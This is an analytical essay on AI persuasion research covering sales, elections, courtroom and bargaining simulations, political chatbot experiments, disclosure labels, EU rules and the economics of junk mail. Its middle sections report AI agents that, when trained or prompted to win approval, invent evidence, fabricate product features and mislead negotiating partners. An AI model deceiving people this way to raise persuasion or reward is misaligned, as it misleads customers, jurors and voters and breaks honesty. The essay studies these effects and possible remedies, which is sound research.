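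| Elections, Llama, votes only | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) | 23.02% → 24.45% (+6%) |
| Elections, Llama, votes and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+9%) |
| Social media, Qwen, votes only | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% (+139%) | 1.60% → 1.69% (+6%) |
| Social media, Qwen, votes and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) |
| Social media, Llama, votes only | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% (−15%) | 0.98% → 1.24% (+27%) |
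| Social media, Llama, votes and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different runs. Llama gained 6.3 percentage points when it learned from votes alone, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from a run that also used comments, which gained 5.9 points. The election figures also come from different runs. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism are Qwen's, from a run that gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all come from one run. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same pairings.

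The largest relative rise in sales misrepresentation came with almost no gain in sales. Qwen went from about 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and still won only 50.1% of the votes. The increase in flagged pitches is small enough that it could easily be chance. On a rough test that treats the messages before and after training as independent samples, only three of the 20 changes in the table are significant at the 5% level: the two rises in Qwen's social media disinformation and the larger of the two falls in Llama's. Eighteen of the 20 changes are increases, which is harder to attribute to chance, although many of them share a baseline and so are not independent.

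False claims can't explain much of the improvement either. When Llama was trained on votes and comments, the share of its sales pitches that were flagged rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if every extra flagged pitch had won all its votes instead of half, that would have added only 0.16 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Milder exaggeration may have contributed more. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case had no claim about the material. After training on votes, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials", and after training on votes and comments, it included a claim that the case was silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

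El and Zou's measure of disinformation is also narrow. GPT-4o checked whether a message contained numbers that were missing from the source. This flags a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it also flags correct figures that weren't in the source, and it misses any falsehood without a number. The populism check flags phrases such as "fight for the people", which may sway voters without misleading them about any fact. People who checked 20 messages for each type of harm agreed with GPT-4o on 18, except for unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

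El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more persuasive. On average, sales misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, while election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Llama's social media disinformation fell again. El and Zou acknowledge that the harms depend on how they describe the audience.

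They also showed real people 49 pairs of sales pitches, one by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with comments. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The published p-value of 0.00016 assumes that the 925 choices were independent, but only 38 people made them, so the result is less certain than that figure implies. At the rate in the table, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a flagged claim. The experiment therefore shows that people liked the trained model's writing, but it can't show whether they were persuaded by its false claims.

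### Training for approval without a rival

During El and Zou's training, both messages come from the same model, much as a monopolist might test two versions of its own advertisement and keep the more popular one. No rival changes its pitch in response, and nobody checks whether the final strategies form an equilibrium. To isolate the effect of rivalry, the researchers would have needed to train a single seller whose customers could refuse to buy, and compare it with sellers trained against each other.

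Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied a single persuader in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using 1,221 cases based on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model, acting as prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, had three turns to persuade a larger Qwen model acting as juror. The researchers trained the prosecutor by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

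With a sceptical juror, whose belief started at 10%, the prosecutor initially invented about one piece of evidence per trial. After 100 training steps, it invented more than six. Training increased the average rise in the juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of two prosecutor models, and from 37 to 86 for the larger. The trained models also invented more claims when they acted as a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for. So training a model to persuade can greatly increase its false claims even when it has no rival.

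Some of these inventions may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the invented claims were true. The more training a model had received, the more often it accepted the same false claims as real evidence, and it made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial.

*Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied bargaining between one buyer and one seller. It found that training agents to maximize their own profit made them better bargainers but less honest. When both sides trained together, total welfare fell. Larger models misled the other side even without this training. In one negotiation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called $1.95 a "fair price" for something it was willing to sell for $1.29.

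Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that rivalry adds to the problem. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, they simulated markets with 30 AI merchants selling products from real catalogues. The merchants invented few features when their products were distinctive, but many when several of them sold the same products. Instructing them to be honest did little to stop this. With one standard honesty instruction, 63% to 80% of listings under competitive pressure contained invented features, depending on the model. Some of that pressure came from the prompts, which told merchants to win at all costs or to match their rivals, so these rates may be higher than competition alone would produce.

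Stronger models behave similarly in Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), where two AI bidders compete for a client's contract and can each rewrite their strategy after a session. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after one revision, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. Even before the revision, 94% of its sessions contained at least one falsehood. But more deception did not win contracts by itself. With explicit permission to deceive, GPT-5 did so in 78% of its turns before any revision, yet won only 8% of contracts. Like El and Zou, Ying and colleagues did not test a version with a single bidder.

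### How credulous customers change the contest

An invented example shows when rivalry rewards false claims. Two sellers offer identical earphones, which are not waterproof, to 1,000 customers. Each customer will buy one pair, earning the seller $10 in profit. Thirty percent of customers believe any claim that the earphones are waterproof and buy from whoever makes it, choosing at random if both sellers do. The rest ignore the claim and split evenly between the sellers. The table gives one seller's profit.

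| | Rival is honest | Rival claims "waterproof" |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Seller claims "waterproof" | $6,500 | $5,000 |

The false claim adds $1,500 whatever the rival does. If it also carries an expected cost of $1,000 in fines or refunds, both sellers still make it, and each ends up with $4,000 instead of $5,000. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it misleads 300 customers as well. In general, if a share s of customers is credulous and the market is worth V in profit, a false claim pays when

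V × s/2 > expected cost of making it

A seller without a rival would earn $10,000 from these customers with or without the claim, so it would have no reason to lie, and rivalry causes the deception in this case. But if the 300 credulous customers would otherwise buy nothing, a single seller would gain $3,000 by lying, more than either rival gained in the table. Rivalry can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to deceive, depending on whether the lie takes customers from a competitor or brings new ones into the market.

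Fully rational customers would know that any seller can call its earphones waterproof, so they would learn nothing from the word. In the formula, s would be zero, and even a lie that cost very little would be unprofitable. If a seller of waterproof earphones could prove the claim, customers would treat a missing proof as a bad sign, and rivalry would encourage sellers to offer evidence. Rational people can still end up poorly informed when nobody offers proof, but they can't be wrong in the same direction on average. A rational juror whose starting belief of 10% was accurate would sometimes become more certain of guilt and sometimes less, but the average belief would stay at 10%, whereas in Wei and colleagues' trials it rose to 96%.

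AI shoppers may be no harder to fool. Yang and colleagues showed four models an honest listing and a copy with invented features. When the copy had one invented feature, Google's Gemma 3 chose it 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at least 95% of the time. In the earphone example, a false claim would win 80% of sales if 60% of customers were credulous, and 95% if 90% were. However, the AI shoppers could not check the claims, while a real shopping assistant could read reviews.

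### Training on real audiences

A model trained on a simulated audience may learn to produce what scores well in the simulation rather than what appeals to real people. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested how well AI systems predict clicks, using experiments in which the news site Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. Without special training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the more popular headline in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, barely better than guessing. It tended to favour headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.1%, and the Qwen model reached 86.5% after training on real clicks.

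El and Zou's test with people suggests their simulation was a fair guide to which sales pitches people prefer. But Jung and An's results make it risky to assume that a simulated audience reacts to false claims as real people would. Real people may know a claim is false, and they discover some lies after they buy.

Meta has used real clicks to train a model that writes advertising text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) taught the model which wording got more clicks by using past advertisements that differed only in their text. Like El and Zou's method, this rewards beating another version of the same message. Meta then gave about 35,000 US advertisers either this model or an older one for ten weeks in 2024. The share of views that led to a click was 6.7% higher for advertisers with the new model (p = 0.03). The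 analysis focused on clicks, views and the number of advertisements created, so it can't show whether the text became less truthful. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to publish and could edit them, so they could have removed false claims.

### Penalties for false claims

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising model from Baidu, the Chinese search company. Training rewards the model for text that is likely to lead to a click and then a purchase or other action, and penalises factual errors and exaggerated or misleading claims. After deployment, the rate of such actions was 9.19% higher than with Baidu's previous system. Persuasion can therefore improve under a penalty for false claims, but this comparison doesn't show how the penalty affected the rate or how many false claims it prevented.

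Wei and colleagues measured that trade-off by deducting 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each type of misleading or coercive tactic it used in a trial. After 200 training steps, the number of these tactics had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. The effect on the juror's belief grew by only 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% in the original training without penalties. When the models were shown honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini before training, tactics fell further, by 72% and 61%, and persuasiveness rose more, by 31% and 49%.

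The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced false or distorted claims, which are the main concern in a market. Honest examples without a penalty helped at first, but the models soon returned to the forbidden tactics. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it but barely changed how often they used misleading or coercive tactics. The same Qwen model played the juror, identified the tactics for the penalty and measured the results, so some of the measured improvement may come from tactics it fails to detect.

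A marketplace usually can't retrain its sellers' models or check every claim, but it does receive complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a merchant's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ)

whenever the complaint rate D exceeds a threshold τ. In their simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so they set τ at 7.5% to protect honest merchants. The merchant's current reputation is r, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. Buyers question a trusted seller's claims less, so each lie brings fewer complaints. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for a given excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

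Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty without a threshold. Dishonest merchants lost sales as their reputations fell, which protected buyers. But the penalty alone hardly changed what the AI merchants wrote. They cut back on invented features only when the researchers added a note after each fall in reputation suggesting that the merchant reconsider its recent changes. When the merchants kept this lesson in memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 to 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented most, and by 17 to 34 points in GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The earphone calculation assumes that sellers respond to costs on their own, but these AI merchants mostly did not.

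Complaints also work only if buyers discover the lie. Someone whose earphones fail in the rain will complain, but someone who bought ordinary cotton labelled "organic" may never find out. Yang and colleagues' penalty stops working when false claims draw hardly more complaints than true ones.

Spot checks could help with such claims. *Verification Required* (2026) describes a persuasion game in which a sender loses its whole persuasion score if a reliable check catches a lie. If a seller in the earphone example lost all its sales whenever a check caught it lying, it would be an equilibrium for both sellers to be honest as long as the chance of being caught was above 23%. Below that, a seller would expect to earn more by lying for a chance at $6,500 than by being honest for a certain $5,000.

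*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes training with peer prediction when no reliable check exists. Peer prediction scores an answer by comparing it with other participants' answers instead of a known right one. The method ranks several answers to each question and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Using it in a marketplace would require other participants who know something about the product, and they are hard to find when only the seller knows what went into it.

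## Opposing political chatbots and the labels on them

A voter who believes a chatbot's false claim about a tax plan may never find out it was false, and can't take back the vote. A customer whose earphones fail in the rain can at least complain, and enough complaints cost the seller money. Voters therefore have to rely more on a rebuttal from the other side, or on a label identifying what they are talking to. How much protection they need depends on how much a single chatbot changes people's views when nobody rebuts it.

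### One chatbot against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

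Most of the human persuaders competed for a top prize of £1,000. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policies and had about eight paid hours to research them. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
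|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their own earlier conversations. The last row compares these debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

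The AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Human and AI persuaders who made more checkable claims had larger effects. The number of accurate claims predicted these effects less well than the total number did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, whose share in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had made things up.

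Typing suits an AI better than a canvasser, because a canvasser can supply more information per minute by talking. The results therefore provide little evidence about doorstep conversations.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

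These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who took part in a follow-up, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. One conversation in the week before an election may therefore help a campaign as much as several in the spring.

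### More claims, more false claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study in *Science*, linked persuasion to the number of claims. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, across 707 political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

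The researchers also assessed 466,769 claims and judged 81% accurate. But the instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

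The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people significantly more. In *Moloch's Bargain*, too, flagged falsehoods were too rare to explain the gain in sales. If errors are mainly a by-product of making many claims, a campaign could check its chatbot's facts without making it much less persuasive. But it would have little incentive to do so, since listeners don't notice the errors.

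Chatbots had smaller effects on support for US presidential candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 election, a conversation with a chatbot that backed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved people by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. *Studies* (2025), an AFP article in The Star, reports a shift of almost 4 points towards Harris among Trump supporters, and up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland.

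Lin and colleagues told every chatbot to stick to facts, but those that promoted right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Two campaigns with equal access to the same AI might therefore get chatbots that differ in accuracy. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the chatbots had these effects even on people who had been warned.

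### When both sides have a chatbot

Every conversation in these political experiments had a single persuader. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which the same people discuss a political issue with AI persuaders from both sides. The effects might cancel out, or the side with better evidence or more money might win.

The closest political evidence predates chatbots. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied opinions about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They gave people competing frames, which are messages that stress one consideration, such as free speech or public safety. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and competition changed the influence of framing without removing it. This may favor a campaign with a good case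 and a small budget, but "quality" meant how compelling people found the argument, not how well the evidence supported it.

Chong and Druckman also reported in 2010 that people who receive competing messages at different times tend to give more weight to the latest one, because the effects of earlier messages fade. If AI conversations work the same way, the effects of two equally persuasive chatbots will cancel out only if they reach people at about the same time.

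There is direct evidence on factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, participants questioned one GPT-4o adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned position. In others, they questioned two advisers that argued for opposite answers. All the advisers had relevant sources to cite. The table shows how often people were right. Its single-adviser figures combine results that Rahman and colleagues list separately by people's initial answers.

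| Advisers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One, arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One, arguing for the falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| Two, arguing for opposite answers | 63% | 70% |

If the two advisers had cancelled each other out completely, accuracy would have stayed at 63%. It rose, but by only about a third as much as it did with an honest adviser alone. People with a single adviser were right only 60% of the time on average, so someone who can't tell which kind they have would do better with two opposing ones. Adding a dishonest adviser would make someone who already had an honest one less accurate.

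In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it close to 50%. The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

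A voter who asked an AI model to judge such a debate might not get the same benefit. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Both studies used questions with a right answer, which many political disagreements lack. They also gave the two sides equal turns, and Carro and colleagues told each debater to use at most 100 words at a time, but campaigns follow no such rules. Since persuaders gain from making more claims, a chatbot with a weak case might compensate by talking for longer or reaching the voter more often. The truth's advantage in these experiments may depend partly on rules that prevented this.

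Money could also buy a better chatbot, but perhaps not a much better one, because a small campaign could improve a small open model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among a chatbot's possible replies. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of the standard August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

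If both sides rely on the same few developers, those developers also gain influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that a developer could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Giving both campaigns equal access to the models would not prevent this.

### Reaching voters

A campaign with no better case and no better chatbot can still win by talking to more people. Suppose each side's chatbot moves everyone it talks to by 13 points, and that the effects add up whatever the order. If both reach every voter, average opinion stays where it was. If one reaches 60% of voters and the other reaches 30%, the average moves towards the first by

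0.6 × 13 − 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 points

But few voters may want to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. Researchers pay participants to do this. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both steps. In two experiments with 10,417 people, a conversation with Claude was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a campaign advertisement. In the first experiment, Claude moved attitudes to immigration by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video moved them by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 for Claude and 0.20 for the video.

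This seems to conflict with the AI's clear win over canvassers and debaters. One difference is that the humans in the videos didn't have to type. Another may be the AI's instructions. Chen, Kalla and colleagues based theirs on canvasser training material, which stresses listening, compassion and rapport. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried an approach modelled on canvassing, it worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

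Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,500 to 20,800 voters instead of 10,000. If its rival also switched to chatbots, much of this advantage would cancel out, as it does when two brands compete for a fixed market. The researchers also warn that campaigns can't yet expand chatbot persuasion as easily as advertising, so the lower price may not hold for millions of voters.

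Changing someone's attitude doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested chatbots with real UK petitions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues summarise its results as showing that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act. In the donation experiment, however, one kind of information, about what each gift would achieve, did lead people to give more. A chatbot that persuades someone about housing policy may therefore need a different approach to get them to vote.

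People are hard to reach, which protects them mainly from campaigns that have to seek them out. This protects them less when they ask a general-purpose assistant about an election, because they have started the conversation themselves. The developer then has their attention, and a campaign could benefit only if the developer sold it access or favoured its side.

### One ruling elite or two

The experiments measure one conversation at a time, while *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what happens over many years if a governing elite can pay to shift public opinion. The elite wants one of two policies and needs the support of at least half the public to enact it. Its preferred policy can change at random from one period to the next. Enacting that policy is worth H to the elite, and moving public support by x costs more as x grows. In the numerical examples, the cost is kx², so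 a lower k means cheaper persuasion.

With a single elite, public opinion stays where it is or moves towards an even split. When support is near 50%, the elite can win a majority for whichever policy it wants next by shifting opinion only slightly. Kunievsky calls an even split maximal polarization, although a model with only two opinions can't represent how far apart or how hostile the two camps are.

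A second elite changes this. The two take turns in power and always want opposite policies, so a narrow majority is easy for the successor to overturn. The elite in power may therefore build a majority so large that overturning it isn't worth the cost. If Δ is the distance from 50% at which this happens, then

kΔ² = H

Suppose H is 1, k is 25, and 60% of people now support the policy the elite wants. The elite is equally likely to want either policy in the next period, and it values that period 90% as much as the present one. By Kunievsky's equations, if it expected to stay in power, its best choice would be to spend a little to lower support to about 57%. If a rival will govern next, its best choice is to raise support to 70%, which costs 0.25. The rival would then have to spend 1 to overturn the majority, no less than it would gain, so it leaves opinion alone. The first elite gets its preferred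 policy in the next period half the time, which is worth 0.45 today.

The table shows what happens in this two-period example as persuasion gets cheaper.

| k | Support the rival won't overturn | What the first elite does |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70% | Raises support to 70% |
| 10 | 82% | Leaves support at 60%, because reaching 82% would cost 0.47 |
| 3 | None | Leaves support at 60%, because the rival could afford to overturn even unanimous support |

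Kunievsky's long-horizon simulations give a similar result. Two elites can lock in lopsided majorities when persuasion is expensive. When it is very cheap, neither can stop the other from overturning a majority, and opinion drifts to an even split, as it does under a single elite. Rivalry therefore holds back the drift only while persuasion is expensive enough, and AI could lower the cost below that level.

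The model can't show whether voters end up closer to the choice they would make with accurate facts, because its messages are neither true nor false. Only the elite in power persuades, so voters never hear both sides at once. An even split among voters isn't a harm by that standard. The harm would come from a government that can get a majority for anything it wants.

### Labels that name the AI and labels that name its purpose

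A label could help voters even when no rival answers the chatbot, but the label lawmakers have mostly chosen seems to do very little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent card before the conversation, and a banner during it, saying the content was AI-generated. A third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

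Opinion moved by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with the fuller disclosure. After adjusting for the policy under discussion, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the difference between the AI label and the fuller disclosure at 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

Almost 98% of people remembered the AI label, so they hadn't overlooked it. They didn't need it, because at least 98% of each group, including the group with no label, knew that they had talked to an AI. Similarly, in Chen, Kalla and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot claimed to be human in half the conversations, and this made no difference to how well it persuaded people.

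The fuller disclosure combined several facts, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its goal might put people off more than learning that it has a goal. But a much vaguer warning also works. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that developers and others can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

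A warning could do harm as well as good if it made people ignore good arguments along with bad ones. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied chatbots that use evidence to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't noticeably weaken the effect. Only 132 people received that message, so the study could easily have missed a modest reduction. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people who know a chatbot's purpose discount its one-sided arguments but accept strong evidence.

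*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists against common misconceptions. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A campaign could exploit this by calling its rival's chatbot biased, even if the chatbot's claims were accurate. Like an attack advertisement, the accusation might help the campaign that makes it while leaving voters less informed.

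Requiring both sides to disclose their purpose would also reduce the advantage of reaching more people. In the earlier example, halving both chatbots' effects would cut the better-funded campaign's gain from 3.9 points to about 2. A campaign is unlikely to disclose this much voluntarily, because it would lose about half its persuasive effect while a rival that disclosed nothing lost none, and because people who saw the fuller disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

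### What EU law requires

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. *AI Act update*, by the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, explains that people must be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. A similar label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Almost everyone in that experiment recognised the AI without help, so the exception may cover many chatbots.

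Article 50 also requires AI-generated content to carry a marker that software can detect. According to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, but neither rule requires them to disclose the text's purpose.

The AI Act sets stricter duties for systems intended to influence how people vote. It classes them as high-risk, which brings requirements such as risk management and human oversight. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, reports that an amending regulation has postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

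The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, comes closer to making persuaders disclose their purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that it requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor, and that a sponsor using personal data to target people must explain how it selected them. They also say that it doesn't govern AI chatbots. A voter could therefore learn who paid for a campaign's banner advertisement and why it reached them, but learn only that the same campaign's chatbot is an AI.

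Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending the logic of the advertising rules to chatbots. Their disclosure would work only if it were true, and a campaign could describe its chatbot's purpose misleadingly, so they want the disclosure to be binding and open to audit. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested doesn't depend on the campaign's honesty, because a platform or an election authority could show it without knowing a particular chatbot's instructions. Neither experiment tested whether people keep heeding a warning after seeing it many times.

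## Junk mail, telemarketing and AI-written applications

A campaign that wants 14 minutes of a voter's time competes with everyone else who writes or calls that day. Senders pay for paper, postage or computing, but not for the attention their messages take or for the other messages that people ignore as a result. In *Information Congestion*, Anderson and de Palma (2008) compare this to overfishing, where each boat ignores how its catch reduces what the others can catch. They report that Americans threw away 46% of their bulk mail unopened.

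### How cheap letters crowd out good ones

In Anderson and de Palma's model, firms decide whether to send a message and the recipient decides how many to examine. Suppose 100 firms can each send one letter to the same person, and the firms are ranked by how much they earn when their letter is opened. The firm ranked n earns 10 − n/10 dollars on average from an opened letter, so the top-ranked firm earns about $10. Opening firm n's letter is worth 2 − n/50 dollars to the recipient. The more profitable firms' letters are worth more to the recipient because both sides gain only when the offer interests the recipient.

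The envelopes all look alike, so the reader opens letters at random and judges the pile by its average. If the top n firms write, the average letter is worth 2 − n/100 dollars. Each extra letter takes more effort than the last, and the m-th costs the reader 5m cents. The reader stops when the next letter would cost more than the average letter is worth, which gives

m = 40 − n/5

Each letter has a chance m/n of being among those opened. Firms keep joining until the last one just covers c, the cost of sending a letter:

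(m/n) × (10 − n/10) = c

The number of letters sent therefore depends on the least profitable sender, but the reader decides how much attention to give them based on the average letter. At 60 cents a letter, 80 firms write and the reader opens 24 letters. The table shows what happens if letters become free or a government adds a charge to the 60 cents.

| Cost to the sender | Free | $0.60 | $3.00 | $6.67 | $8.00 |
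|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 100 | 80 | 50 | 33 | 20 |
| Letters opened | 20 | 24 | 30 | 33 | 20 |
| Reader's gain | $10.00 | $14.40 | $22.50 | $27.80 | $26.00 |
| Top firm's profit | $2.00 | $2.40 | $3.00 | $3.33 | $2.00 |
| All firms' profit | $100.00 | $96.00 | $75.00 | $55.60 | $20.00 |
| Revenue from the charge | $0 | $0 | $120.00 | $202.20 | $148.00 |
| Total welfare | $110.00 | $110.40 | $217.50 | $285.60 | $194.00 |

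A charge of $2.40 raises the cost to $3.00. Thirty of the weakest firms drop out, so the average letter improves and the reader opens a larger share of them. The 20 best firms earn more even though they pay the charge, because their letters are twice as likely to be opened. The other firms lose, but the revenue from the charge would more than cover their losses.

If AI made letters free to send, the firms would save the $48 they now spend. Total welfare would still fall slightly, because the extra letters would be worse than the existing ones and the reader would open fewer letters.

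Once the cost reaches $6.67, the reader opens everything. Raising it further only removes letters the reader would have been glad to open. At $8.00, both the reader and the top firm are worse off than at $6.67.

The best result in this example is 67 letters, all opened, with total welfare of $382, but no charge on senders can achieve it. The reader ignores the firms' profits and would stop opening letters long before the 67th unless someone paid them about $2 for each one opened. Anderson and de Palma point out that a reader could collect such a payment without reading anything. Television avoids this problem by offering programmes that people want to watch.

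### When a charge backfires

If every letter is worth the same to the reader, a charge for sending letters doesn't change how many the reader opens. It still helps firms as a group if they get the revenue back, because they send fewer letters that go unopened.

The charge does harm if the most profitable letters are the worst for the reader. Suppose the letter from firm n is worth n/50 dollars to the reader, so the top firm's letter is worth almost nothing. At 60 cents a letter, 70 firms write and the reader opens 14 letters. A charge drives out the least profitable firms first, and in this case they send the letters the reader values most. The average letter gets worse, and the reader opens fewer. With the $2.40 charge, even the top firm could expect only $2 from a letter that costs $3, so no firm writes.

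Anderson and de Palma call this a Gresham's law of junk mail, after the saying that bad money drives out good. It's a serious problem with AI persuaders if deception is profitable, because a charge of a few cents would deter an honest shop with a small margin before it deterred a fraudster who makes thousands of dollars from each victim.

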